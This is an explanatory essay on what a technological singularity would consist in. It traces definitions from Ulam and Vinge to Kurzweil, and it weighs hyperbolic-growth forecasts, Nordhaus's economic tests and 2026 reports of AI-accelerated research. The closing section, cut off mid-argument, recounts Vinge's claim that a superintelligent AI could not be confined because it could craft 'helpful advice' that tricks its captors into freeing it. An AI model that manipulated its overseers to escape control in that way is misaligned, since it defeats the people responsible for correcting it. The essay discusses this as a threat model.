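# What a technological singularity would consist in: its timing, its substance, and what it would mean for life to change in kind

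## Where the word comes from and what it has been used to mean

A technological singularity is, roughly, a point in history after which technology has changed human life so much, or is changing it so fast, that the old ways of living and anticipating the future no longer apply. In 2026 several prominent people said the singularity had arrived, and others denied it. They used different definitions, and the history of the word partly explains why.

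### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

Accounts of the term's origin usually start with a tribute that the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam published in 1958 to his late friend John von Neumann. Ulam recalled a conversation about "the ever accelerating progress of technology and changes in the mode of human life", which he said gave the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". The attribution to von Neumann rests on this one sentence, which is Ulam's paraphrase.

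Ulam's account already contains two different claims. One is about pace, since progress is "ever accelerating", which makes the singularity look near. The other is about outcome, since human affairs in their present form end at the singularity. Ulam described this outcome only as an ending and recorded nothing about what would follow.

Later retellings have made von Neumann seem concerned mainly with the speed of progress, rather than with changes in human life. In *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity*, a collection of the best-known definitions, the blogger Nikola Danaylov (2012) replaced Ulam's words about changes in the mode of human life with an ellipsis, so that the sentence went straight from the progress of technology to the singularity. He also included what he called von Neumann's "alleged" definition, in which progress becomes "incomprehensibly rapid and complicated".

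Writers also differ over the origin of the metaphor. *The technological singularity definition* (2016), an entry on a blog about the hypothesis, traces it to black holes rather than mathematics. This is doubtful for von Neumann's use of the word. "Essential singularity" is a standard term in complex analysis for a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every complex number, and physicists began to speak of black holes only in the 1960s. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and science-fiction writer who made the word popular, introduced the comparison with black holes. The Long Now Foundation quotes Stephen Hawking as saying that the laws of science and our ability to predict would break down at the centre of a black hole. Replying to critics in 1998, Vinge said that he had taken the word from general relativity, which had no doubt taken it from mathematics. He meant a place where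 a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description is needed, not that anything becomes infinite.

In 1965, between von Neumann and Vinge, the British mathematician I. J. Good described a mechanism for the singularity without using the word. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Vinge (1993) includes this condition when he quotes Good in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, but Danaylov omits it.

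This argument doesn't specify a rate. If each generation of machines needed thirty years to design the next, the argument would still hold, and human intelligence would still fall far behind, only some centuries later. The word "explosion" adds the claim that this happens quickly. *Recursive self-improvement* is AI doing the work of building its more capable successors, at whatever rate, whereas an *intelligence explosion* is a rapid rise to superintelligence in which each generation of machines designs a more intelligent one. The idea of machines improving themselves is old. In 1847, as Danaylov found, a magazine editor named R. Thornton worried that calculating machines might one day plan to remedy their own defects and then "grind out ideas beyond the ken of mortal mind".

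The loop ends in *superintelligence*, a mind that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *FAQ*, included general wisdom and social skills along with scientific creativity, so a machine that only outdid every mathematician would not qualify. His definition specifies no date or rate of progress, and it leaves open whether the mind is conscious and whether it runs on a computer, a network or an augmented human brain.

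Accounts differ on when the modern use of "singularity" began, but Danaylov dates it to an article Vinge wrote for *Omni* magazine in January 1983. Vinge predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He was worried partly as a writer, and complained that a novelist who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead now had to put a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

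Most later writers go back to Vinge's 1993 essay, which he presented at a symposium co-sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. In it he compared the coming change to the rise of human life on Earth and said that the creation of entities with greater than human intelligence would cause it. He listed four routes, of which AI was only one: computers that "wake up", large networks that wake up together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human intellect. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

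Vinge's essay describes the essence of the singularity in two different ways. Early on, Vinge remarked that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind, whereas for him "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". Without it, he thought, there would only be more technical riches than anyone could properly absorb. A few pages later, describing a future in which machines never wake up, he wrote that such a world would lack "the intellectual runaway which is the essence of the Singularity". Superhumanity is a condition, while a runaway is a fast process. Vinge expected the two to come together, so he had no need to choose between them, but a reader in 2026 has to choose in order to decide whether the singularity has occurred.

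The inventor Ray Kurzweil explicitly included both the pace of change and its depth, meaning how much of what people live by changes. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), as Danaylov quotes it, defines the singularity as a future period in which "the pace of technological change will be so rapid, its impact so deep" that it transforms human life irreversibly and alters the concepts that give meaning to people's lives, from business models to "the cycle of human life, including death itself". Read strictly, this definition requires both pace and depth, so it would exclude a society that took a thousand years to abolish death, as well as one that replaced its gadgets every week but otherwise lived as before. The subtitle of his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, is *When We Merge with AI*, which refers to both a time and an outcome.

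Philosophers writing about the singularity now tend to start from a narrower definition of the same mixed type. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, David Thorstad defines the hypothesis as the claim that self-improving artificial agents will quickly exceed the average person's intelligence by orders of magnitude. The word "quickly" makes this a claim about speed as well as outcome.

### Sandberg's nine meanings

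In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Anders Sandberg counted nine meanings of the term in the literature and reported that some critics wanted to drop it altogether. The table shortens his list. The last two columns, which are not his, classify each meaning as a claim about pace, outcome or what people can know, and note where the classification is open to doubt.

| | Meaning in Sandberg's list | Kind of claim | Doubt about the sorting |
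|---|---|---|---|
| A | *Accelerating change*: technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it | Pace | Slight: the social change is a claim about outcome, though a vague one |
| B | *Self-improving technology*: better technology allows faster development of newer and better technology | Pace | Some: this is a cause of speed, and the speed itself stays open |
| C | *Intelligence explosion*: smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | Pace and outcome | Serious: the loop concerns pace, the resulting minds are an outcome |
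| D | *Emergence of superintelligence* | Outcome | None |
| E | *Prediction horizon*: rapid change or superhuman intelligence makes the future impossible to predict | Knowledge | Slight: the cause of the ignorance may be pace or outcome |
| F | *Phase transition*: a shift to new forms of organisation, such as posthuman or artificial successors to humanity | Outcome | Slight: one variant, long stability with sudden bursts of change, is partly about tempo |
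| G | *Complexity disaster*: growing complexity raises both payoffs and instability until a crisis, after which the dynamics must be different | Outcome | Serious: "different dynamics" may mean a different world or only a different growth curve |
| H | *Inflexion point*: growth follows an S-shaped curve, and the singularity is where acceleration turns into deceleration | Pace | None |
| I | *Infinite progress*: the rate of progress in some domain goes to infinity in finite time | Pace | None |

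Four of the nine meanings are mainly about pace (A, B, H and I), two about outcome (D and F) and one about knowledge (E). C and G don't fit neatly into any of these groups. Sandberg put them with the growth meanings because they involve an increase in technological or cognitive capability. That suits his purpose of comparing growth models, but it obscures the fact that people waiting for an intelligence explosion are usually more interested in the resulting intelligence than in the growth.

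People who agree that the singularity is a matter of pace can still disagree about when it happens. Under meaning A it is a time of acceleration, while under meaning H it is the moment when acceleration stops, so someone who held meaning H would look for signs of slowing. Sandberg judged that almost nobody finds meaning I plausible, but he complained that many people dismiss the whole subject because they assume it is the only meaning.

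Sandberg also treated speed as something that can vary while the meaning stays the same. On his account, a singularity may be local, when one entity or small group takes off, or global, when the whole economy does. It may run on the timescale of computers, hardware development, human lives or history. One of his models has no acceleration. Human intelligence stays at a constant level X while machine intelligence grows linearly, as a + bt, from far below. The machines reach the human level at time (X − a)/b and stay ahead afterwards. This may well startle observers, who notice differences near the human level much more than differences far below it, even though the rate of progress, b, is constant. Sandberg classed this model under meanings D and F, so superintelligence and a new form of organisation can both arrive, at least in theory, without acceleration.

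A division into three schools has become more familiar than the list of nine. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed it in an essay on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2007), naming the schools accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion. He argued that their core claims support one another but that their strong claims tend to conflict. Danaylov gives the example of Kurzweil, who extends present trends smoothly past the arrival of superhuman intelligence. If Good was right, the trend should turn sharply upward at that point, and if Vinge was right, nobody should be able to predict the trend beyond it. Bostrom later avoided the dispute by saying at the start of *Superintelligence* that the book was not about the "miscellaneous notions" grouped under the term "singularity".

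### Bostrom's three claims and More's three singularities

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson collected comments on Vinge's essay. Bostrom, in his comment, distinguished three claims: Verticality (at some point technological development becomes extremely fast), Superintelligence (somebody creates minds beyond the human) and Unpredictability (past some point nobody can know what will happen). Vinge appeared to believe all three. Bostrom asked whether, if the first two came true but Unpredictability failed, we should say that there was no singularity or that there was one and Vinge was mistaken about its nature. He thought the question was purely verbal, but wanted an answer so that people would not talk past one another.

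In his replies, Vinge called Verticality "just a plausible side effect" of creating superintelligence. He also agreed with Bostrom that nanotechnology, the building of things molecule by molecule, would not bring a singularity without superintelligence, because design problems would pile up and progress would level off. So a singularity in his sense requires Superintelligence but not Verticality. Whether it requires Unpredictability is less clear. Vinge reduced his position to two points: that superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of a few more years of progress, and that its existence would yield "forms of progress that are qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". The second point is milder than "unknowable" but still concerns knowledge, and he may have meant it as part of the definition or as a forecast. Ten years later, in an interview that David Orban published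 in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he settled on a single condition, making or becoming things smarter than humans, which he called the "crux". He still believed in the horizon, more firmly than most people.

Hanson had at first taken Vinge's claim to be entirely about timing. He argued that few thoughtful people would deny that our descendants, given a billion years, might build superhuman minds and a barely imaginable world. In Hanson's view, Vinge was radical because he expected superhuman minds within decades and the transformation of the world a few years later. Vinge replied in the email discussion among Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), listing three possibilities at the highest level: no singularity, a singularity with a hard (sudden) takeoff, and one with a soft (gradual) takeoff. He was betting on a very hard takeoff, but he counted the gradual case as a singularity too. Hanson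 gave way, concluding that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes will come with superhuman minds, and that his dramatic opinions on how soon and how fast were "not part of his concept". Hanson meant this as a complaint, because it left him with nothing definite to test. But it accurately describes what Vinge had written that week, so the writer whom people most associate with a sudden singularity is among those who do not define it by suddenness.

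In another message, which Hanson (1998) passed on to the same discussion in *Singularity*, Vinge explained why he preferred "singularity" to "horizon". He argued that human minds are flexible and had coped with earlier technological horizons, but this time he expected a change on the order of the difference between a chimpanzee and a human. His reason concerned the depth of the change rather than its speed.

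Max More, one of the first philosophers of transhumanism (the movement to overcome human limits through technology), classified singularities differently. In More and Kurzweil (2002), *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity*, he described three. The *wall* is a time horizon beyond which we can say nothing useful about the future, and it may be fixed or recede as we advance. In the *AI singularity*, which he associated with the roboticist Hans Moravec, superintelligent machines appear immediately after human-level ones and advance rapidly, and people have no guaranteed place. The *surge* is a historically brief passage from the human condition to a posthuman one of "agelessness, super-intelligence, and physical, intellectual, and emotional self-sculpting".

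The wall is the same idea as Bostrom's Unpredictability, and the AI singularity combines his Superintelligence and Verticality. The surge has no counterpart in Bostrom's scheme, for two reasons. First, it is a whole condition of life in which greater intelligence is only one element, and More thought it fairly likely that very long life would come before superintelligence. Second, the change has to be fast by historical standards, but its rate "need not remotely approach infinity", and people may reach the posthuman condition in stages and at different times. He expected a surge, with a best guess of around the middle of the century. Kurzweil replied that a wall would require infinite change, while a surge is compatible with exponential growth, and his own predictions implied at least a surge.

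### Timing and substance

These lists reflect two views of what the word applies to. On the *timing view*, a change is a singularity because of when or how fast it happens, whatever the change is. The writer Kevin Kelly came close to a pure case in a definition that Danaylov includes, which places the singularity at the point when the next five minutes bring more change than the last million years. Kelly did not specify what the change would consist in. On the *substance view*, a change is a singularity because of what life or the world becomes, however long that takes. The emergence of superintelligence, Sandberg's meaning D, is a pure case.

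Someone can predict when the singularity will happen without defining it by its timing. Vinge predicted that superhuman minds would appear between 2005 and 2030. If they appear in 2080 instead, his prediction will have been wrong, but the event will still be a singularity in his sense. Mixed definitions such as Kurzweil's and Thorstad's require both a certain outcome and a certain speed, so they belong to neither the timing view nor the substance view. The prediction horizon also fits neither view, because it depends on who is trying to foresee the future. Vinge acknowledged this when he said that a person who became greater than human would see a horizon where the rest of us see a singularity.

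The two views can disagree about whether a change is a singularity. Suppose that over five centuries people stop ageing, acquire minds far beyond any present mind and organise their affairs in ways we could not understand, with no decade bringing much more change than the 1990s did. This would be a singularity on the substance view but not on the timing view. Now suppose that output doubles every month for ten years but consists throughout of more cars, films and kitchens. This would be a singularity only on the timing view. Someone who holds the timing view therefore needs growth rates and dates to decide whether a singularity has occurred, while someone who holds the substance view needs a description of how people, or their successors, live.

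That description doesn't specify what has to change. Holders of the substance view disagree about this, so it is a family of views. There are four main candidates.

Longer life is the most disputed of them. Agelessness comes first in More's account of the posthuman condition, and Kurzweil's definition extends to death. The futurist Michael Anissimov, whom Danaylov also quotes, wanted to exclude longer life. He wrote that the original idea was greater-than-human intelligence accelerating progress, with "No life extension" and no biotechnology in general. Vinge took a middle position. He thought immortality achievable after the singularity but doubted that it could be had without mental growth, since a mind that never grew would resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years.

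Of the proposed answers to what a singularity would consist in, greater-than-human intelligence has the most support, from Good through Vinge to Bostrom. It is also the answer people most often mistake for the whole idea.

A different society is the candidate closest to Ulam's wording, since "human affairs" are what people do together. Sandberg's phase transition is also mainly a change in society, in which people might become parts of a larger organism, as cells once became parts of animals. In this version, individuals need not be smarter or live longer than we do.

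Different purposes are the least developed of the four. Kurzweil alluded to them when he wrote of the concepts that give meaning to people's lives, and More did when he wrote of emotional self-sculpting. Vinge once suggested that after the singularity people might be able to reach any goal that they can state and whose success they can objectively measure, and he asked what a human being would do next. He soon allowed that there would be exceptions.

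## The singularity as a date on which growth runs away

On the timing view, a singularity needs a date, or at least a recognisable period, at which change becomes extremely fast. Hyperbolic growth gives such a date, at least on paper, because its formula reaches infinity at a calculable time. The best-known calculation of this kind gave Friday, 13 November 2026. Exponential growth, which is how technologists often describe progress, never reaches infinity at a finite date, although many people assume it must run away sooner or later.

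### Why an exponential curve has no knee

A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by the same percentage every year, so each doubling takes the same time. The formula is x = ae^(rt), where a is the starting value, r the growth rate and t the time. If we start the clock s years later, the new curve is ae^(r(t+s)), which equals the old curve multiplied by the constant e^(rs). Moving the starting point therefore only rescales the curve, so any two stretches of equal length have the same shape once the vertical axis is relabelled.

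In his exchange with More, Kurzweil said that an exponential function starts slowly and then grows explosively past what he called the "knee of the curve". If computing power doubles every two years, a plot of it from 1980 to 2000 is nearly flat until the mid-1990s and then shoots up. A plot from 2000 to 2020, with the vertical axis rescaled to fit the page, has the same shape, but the bend is now in the mid-2010s and the steep rise of the 1990s would look flat. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, the plot is a straight line.

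An exponential quantity can still cross a threshold on a definite date, as when a computer first matches the number of operations per second in a human brain. But the date is then important because of the threshold, and someone has to justify that threshold. The growth rate only determines how long it takes to get there. Thorstad calculates that a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2% annual growth. With a doubling every two years, it takes twenty. In either case, the next thousandfold increase takes just as long. Exponential growth accelerates in absolute terms, since each year adds more than the last, but its percentage rate stays the same.

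Kurzweil made a stronger claim about computing power. He said it doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle and every year by 2002, so that the rate of exponential growth was itself growing exponentially. A "double exponential" like this accelerates in percentage terms but is still finite at every date. Its growth rate has no knee either, because that rate follows an ordinary exponential. In his simplest model, Kurzweil assumed that computing power is proportional to knowledge of how to build computers, and that this knowledge accumulates in proportion to computing power. These assumptions give only ordinary exponential growth, so a feedback loop in which technology improves technology isn't enough by itself to produce a date on which growth runs away.

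### Growth that reaches infinity

For a date, the percentage growth rate has to rise with the size of the thing that is growing. The simplest equation with this property is

x′ = kx²

where x′ is the speed at which x increases and k is a constant. The percentage rate, x′/x, is kx, so a quantity that is twice as large grows at twice the rate. To solve the equation, divide both sides by x², which gives x′/x² = k. The left side is the speed at which 1/x decreases. So 1/x falls by the same amount, k, every year, and anything that falls steadily reaches zero. If T is the date at which it does, then 1/x = k(T − t), and

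x = 1/(k(T − t)).

At T the denominator is zero and x is infinite. x doubles each time the remaining time, T − t, halves. If T is a century away, the first doubling takes 50 years, the second 25, the third 12.5, and infinitely many doublings fit into the century. Unlike in the exponential case, the starting value x₀ matters, because the time left is 1/(kx₀).

The exponent doesn't have to be 2. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) uses the general form x′ = sx^(1+B), where s is a constant. Growth is exponential if B is zero, but x goes to infinity in finite time if B is even slightly greater than zero.

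The economist Michael Kremer offered an explanation for why human population might obey such an equation. His paper *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) starts from the fact that an invention costs the same to make however many people use it. His model has three steps.

1. Output is Y = Ap^α, where A is the level of technology and p the population. Land is fixed, so α is less than one and each extra worker adds less than the last. Output per person is Ap^(α−1).
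2. Following Malthus, population grows until output per person has fallen to a fixed subsistence level, ȳ. This makes p equal to (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α)), so the growth rate of population is 1/(1 − α) times the growth rate of technology.
3. Each person has the same chance of inventing something, whatever the size of the population. If g is research productivity per person, technology grows at the rate A′/A = gp.

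Putting the third step into the second gives p′/p = gp/(1 − α), and therefore

p′ = [g/(1 − α)]p².

One factor of p comes from people having children, as in any population, and the other comes from people having ideas, which allow more of everyone's children to survive.

The long record fits this reasonably well. In Kremer's table, population grew about fivefold between 1700 and 1960, and its growth rate rose about sixfold. He also found that, among regions with no contact with one another, those with larger initial populations had faster technological change. The result doesn't depend on ideas staying equally easy to find. When Kremer assumed that each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, the growth rate of population became proportional to roughly p^(2/3) instead of p, and the curve still reached infinity.

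### Friday, 13 November 2026

Kremer was following an article in *Science* from 1960, in which Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois fitted a hyperbola to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. They reasoned that people, unlike fruit flies in a milk bottle, can communicate and cooperate, so that a larger population might grow faster instead of slower. Their best fit was

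N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. The exponent is so close to one that this is almost exactly the formula derived above. The date 2026.87 falls on 13 November 2026, which was indeed a Friday. Naming a particular day was partly showmanship, since the margin of error on the date was 5.5 years either way. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* reported that von Foerster did not really believe humanity would breed itself to infinity and used the equation to get attention.

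The table compares the formula with what happened. The formula's growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left. The actual figures for 1960 and 1980 come from Kremer and the later ones from United Nations estimates.

| Year | Population by the formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) | Annual growth by the formula | Actual annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% | 2.0% |
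| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 14.4% | 1.0% |

The world had more people than the formula predicted until the mid-1990s, more than thirty years after the article appeared. By 2020, the formula gave more than three times the actual population. For 12 November 2026 it gives about 62 trillion people, when the real number was about 8.3 billion. The problem was visible much sooner in the growth rate, which peaked at 2.1% around 1970, while the formula required it to keep rising to levels no human population has ever reached.

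The blog post *End of the world in 2026?* blames the failure on the model's lack of a resource limit. This is doubtful, because birth rates fell furthest in countries where food was plentiful. Kremer's explanation fits better. Population takes time to respond to new technology, so when technology improves quickly, incomes rise above subsistence. At high incomes people have fewer children, and the second step of his model stops holding. Technology can then keep improving without a matching increase in population.

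If so, the acceleration might continue in economic output, which depends on how much each person produces as well as on how many people there are. The blog post *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long world output took to double, starting from AD 0. The first doubling took 1,000 years, and the next ones took 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15, the last of these ending in 1975. The next doubling took longer, at 20 years, and the one after that more than 20. Output growth has therefore also fallen below its hyperbolic trend, though much less decisively than population growth.

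Researchers who fit hyperbolas to these records get very different dates. Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, found that the best-fitting hyperbola for world output went to infinity in 2004. Roodman, using output since 10,000 BC and allowing for random shocks, got a median date of 2047. For population, a hyperbola with the exponent changed to 1.17 also fits reasonably well and goes to infinity around 2100. The dates differ partly because the early data are poor. Kremer puts the population in AD 1 at 170 million, other estimates run to about 300 million, and von Foerster's formula gives 95 million. One contributor to *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, had built an elaborate statistical model of this history but admitted that, with data so bad, fancy mathematics might give no more insight than verbal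 argument.

### What an infinite value could mean

No population or economy will ever be infinite, so the date is never literally correct. The physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette argued in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (2001) that it is still informative, because singularities "are not present in reality but foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". They give the example of a coin spinning on a table. In the idealised equations, the coin wobbles faster and faster and completes infinitely many turns in a finite time. A real coin follows the equations closely until friction takes over, and then stops at about the time the equations give.

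They fitted population, world output and several stock indices and put the critical date at 2052, give or take ten years. On their reading, the peak in population growth around 1970 shows friction setting in, and humanity may already have entered the transition. The roughly eighty years between that peak and 2052 are only about 4% of the two thousand years they studied.

One problem with this is that it's hard to see what evidence would count against it. Continued acceleration would count as a sign that the critical date is approaching, and a slowdown as a sign that it is near. Johansen and Sornette did make a testable forecast, but it failed. Their curve had the Dow Jones index reaching 36,000 to 40,000 between 2018 and 2020, but the index ended 2020 at about 30,600 and did not close above 40,000 until May 2024.

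The second problem is that they could not say what the transition leads to. They sketched a severe recession in which rich communities hide behind fortifications, a smooth passage to a society that values knowledge above material wealth, and the colonisation of other planets, followed by renewed acceleration towards another singularity centuries later. These futures differ widely, and the fitted curve gives no reason to prefer any of them. Roodman had the same problem. His fitted model makes an eventual explosion all but certain, but when he simulated a related model in which economic activity wears down natural resources, the approach of the explosion destroyed the resources and output fell to zero. He suggested that the infinities may really be a sign that the human project is unstable.

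So anyone who predicts a singularity from a hyperbola has predicted, at most, that the present pattern of growth will end. To say what will follow, they need a source other than the growth curve. They are then describing what the world becomes, which is the subject of the substance view.

Still, the absurdity of infinite output is a poor reason to discard the models altogether. Sandberg points out that some growth theorists choose their equations to exclude an infinity, and he objects that a model may describe growth accurately for centuries and fail only near the end. Roodman adds that steady growth is harder to explain than acceleration. Standard models produce steady growth only if the modeller assumes that some input grows at a steady rate, whereas acceleration follows easily once people, capital and technology all help one another grow. His own model has the opposite weakness, because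 it gave a low probability to the slow, steady growth of recent decades.

### A jump in the growth rate

Hanson describes a definite event that doesn't require infinite growth. He modelled the history of world output as a series of exponential "modes", each with its own constant doubling time. In the version he preferred, output doubled about every 224,000 years while people lived by hunting, about every 909 years once farming took over, and eventually about every six years under industry. The transition from one mode to the next can be dated, at least roughly, even though growth is finite before, during and after it.

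In *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum, Hanson wrote that these transitions "constituted singularities". He used rounder numbers there, with output doubling every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under industry, so that farming sped up growth by a factor of about 250 and industry by about 60. Each transition took less time than output had previously taken to double. Another of similar size would make the world economy double every week to every month. If it came on as gradually as the Industrial Revolution, output would be doubling yearly within three years of the first noticeable departure from normal growth.

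This is the clearest form of the timing view, because it gives an unmistakable threshold that does not depend on how someone draws a graph. Surprisingly, if Hanson is right, there have already been at least two singularities.

His forecasts of the next jump are much weaker than his definition. They rest on only two or three past transitions, and the results depend on how he joins the modes together. When he simply added exponentials, the possible doubling times for the next mode ranged from about two and a half weeks to four years. In the version he preferred, which allows modes to help or displace one another, the range was one to two and a half weeks, although this version fitted the past only slightly better. In that version, the economy's doubling time was also falling from about 15 years to six. Instead, by Roodman's figures, world output took 19 years to double after 2000.

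### Tests for an economic singularity

To test for acceleration, economists need a growth threshold well below a doubling of output every week. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, used 20% a year, at which output doubles in just under four years. A report on "explosive growth" published by Open Philanthropy, a foundation, considers 30% a year, at which output doubles in about two years and eight months. Both numbers are conventions, and 19% growth would still be far from normal. But they let economists test the timing view against national accounts.

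The report took seriously the objection that 30% growth lies far outside anything observed. It answered that growth has sped up greatly before, and that 120 years of steady growth are not enough to rule out another acceleration. This is a reason to keep an open mind, but it isn't evidence that an acceleration is coming, which is why Nordhaus looked for signs that would appear in advance.

His starting point was a puzzle. The cost of a standard computation fell by about 53% a year between 1940 and 2014, one of the fastest sustained improvements in any technology, and yet the economy did not speed up. To explain this he divided inputs into information capital, such as computers and software, and everything else, which he treated as labour. The growth of output is then

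(share of information capital × its growth) + (share of labour × its growth)

where the growth of information capital includes its improvement in quality. Suppose that information capital has a share of 5% and grows by 50% a year. It adds two and a half percentage points to growth. If its share drops to 1%, it adds half a point, however good the computers are.

Information capital's share depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how readily producers swap one input for another as relative prices change. If it is above one, producers buy so much of the cheapening input that its share rises towards 100%. Since information capital can be used to make more information capital, growth then accelerates without limit. If the elasticity is below one, the share shrinks towards zero and the slow input limits growth. As Nordhaus put it, consumers may love their iPhones, but they cannot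 eat the electronic output. He also simulated an elasticity of 1.25 with technology improving by 10% a year. Growth looked unremarkable for decades, then soared after about 70 years.

This led him to six tests, which he applied to American data up to about 2015.

| What Nordhaus measured | What an approaching singularity requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour | Above one | Ambiguous: too close to one to tell |
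| Productivity growth | Acceleration | Negative: it peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 |
| Capital's share of income (the rest is labour's) | A rise | Positive, but at this rate it reaches 80% only around 2100 |
| Capital relative to output | An accelerating rise | Negative: a slow fall since 1960 |
| Information capital as a share of all capital | A rise | Positive, but it would take more than a century to dominate |
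| Productivity outside information technology, as a check on mismeasurement | Rapid growth | Negative |

The 80% mark matters because growth in his simulation passed 20% a year at about that point. He concluded that the singularity was not near. On the demand side, he found that the goods whose prices fell fastest took a slightly declining share of consumers' spending, which slowed total growth by about 0.1% a year.

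His data end before the current generation of AI, so they can't settle the matter for 2026, but newer figures don't show a runaway either. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Axios, November 2026) gives the government's revised estimate of 25 November, which put annualised US growth at 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026. That is fast for a rich country, but less than a quarter of Nordhaus's threshold and a seventh of 30%. Investment in AI accounts for some of this growth. Productivity is a better test, because a data centre counts as output when a company builds it, whether or not it ever makes anyone more productive. *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, November 2026) reported that output per hour was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, a growth rate at the low end of the range for the past two years. At that rate, output per hour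 doubles in about 33 years.

These numbers rule out the claim that an economic singularity has already happened. They are weaker evidence about whether one is coming, since the early decades look ordinary in Nordhaus's own simulation.

### Faster progress in AI research

People who think a runaway has begun usually point to AI itself. METR, an independent evaluator, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR first published the measure in March 2025, when the horizon was about an hour, and estimated that it was doubling about every seven months. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on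 a newer, harder set of tasks.

A shrinking doubling time could mean that growth is hyperbolic, or that it jumped once from one constant exponential rate to a faster one. If growth is hyperbolic and follows x′ = kx², a doubling time of 3.6 months puts infinity less than eight months away. Two doubling times are too few to distinguish these cases, and von Foerster chose the wrong curve even with two thousand years of data.

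The better evidence for acceleration comes from internal data at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. METR (November 2026) used this data in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* to estimate that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It also estimated that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. On 10 November 2026, in its amended S-1 (the filing a company makes before selling shares to the public), Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress, but it based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

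Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. The laboratory attributed one new model's above-trend score to more computing power and investment. The following month its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told an interviewer that AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, November 2026).

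The reports may all be true. AI can contribute a lot to research while the overall pace stays the same, if the remaining problems are getting harder, and two laboratories using different measures can also progress at different speeds. Together, the reports make it likely that AI is speeding up research in at least one place. They don't establish that growth is running away. One doubling of speed isn't enough for that, because each gain in capability would have to keep bringing a further gain in speed. Whether this would happen is the subject of the argument about an intelligence explosion.

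Even if it does, and AI research becomes ten or a hundred times faster, the rest of the economy may not speed up with it. Thorstad points out that if nine-tenths of a process can be sped up without limit and the last tenth can't be sped up at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. A drug that a model designs in an afternoon still has to go through trials in patients who take months to recover or relapse. Hanson similarly notes that parts of the economy have often grown much faster than the whole, but have almost always slowed down as the size of the whole began to limit them.

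The exceptions make the question hard. Hanson notes that the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since roughly 1750, when world output took around a century to double. Two hundred years later, output was doubling every 15 years too. If the industrial economy grew out of science, someone who looked only at total output in 1750 would have missed its beginnings. A sector that makes up 1% of the economy and doubles every year will be more than half of the economy within seven years if the rest grows by 2% a year and people keep spending more on the sector as it grows.

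## The singularity as a limit on what can be predicted

A hyperbola gives no information about what happens after the date at which it reaches infinity, but a better method than curve fitting might. Some people define the singularity as the point past which no method of prediction works. Sandberg lists this definition as the *prediction horizon*, and More lists it as the wall.

### Vinge's argument

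The case for a horizon has two premises:

1. Once minds greater than ours exist, they will shape the future.
2. We cannot foresee what minds greater than ours will do.

It follows that we cannot foresee the future past their arrival.

In support of the first premise, Vinge argued that an ultraintelligent machine would not be humankind's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. He also doubted that anyone could keep it locked up. He reasoned that a prisoner who thought a million times faster than her captors could spend years of her own time devising "helpful advice" that would also set her free. Max More disagreed in 1998. He expected a superintelligence to need money, experiments and the cooperation of slower organisations, so the old rules would go on working for years. If he was right, there may still be a limit on what can be predicted, but it comes some time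 after superintelligence arrives.

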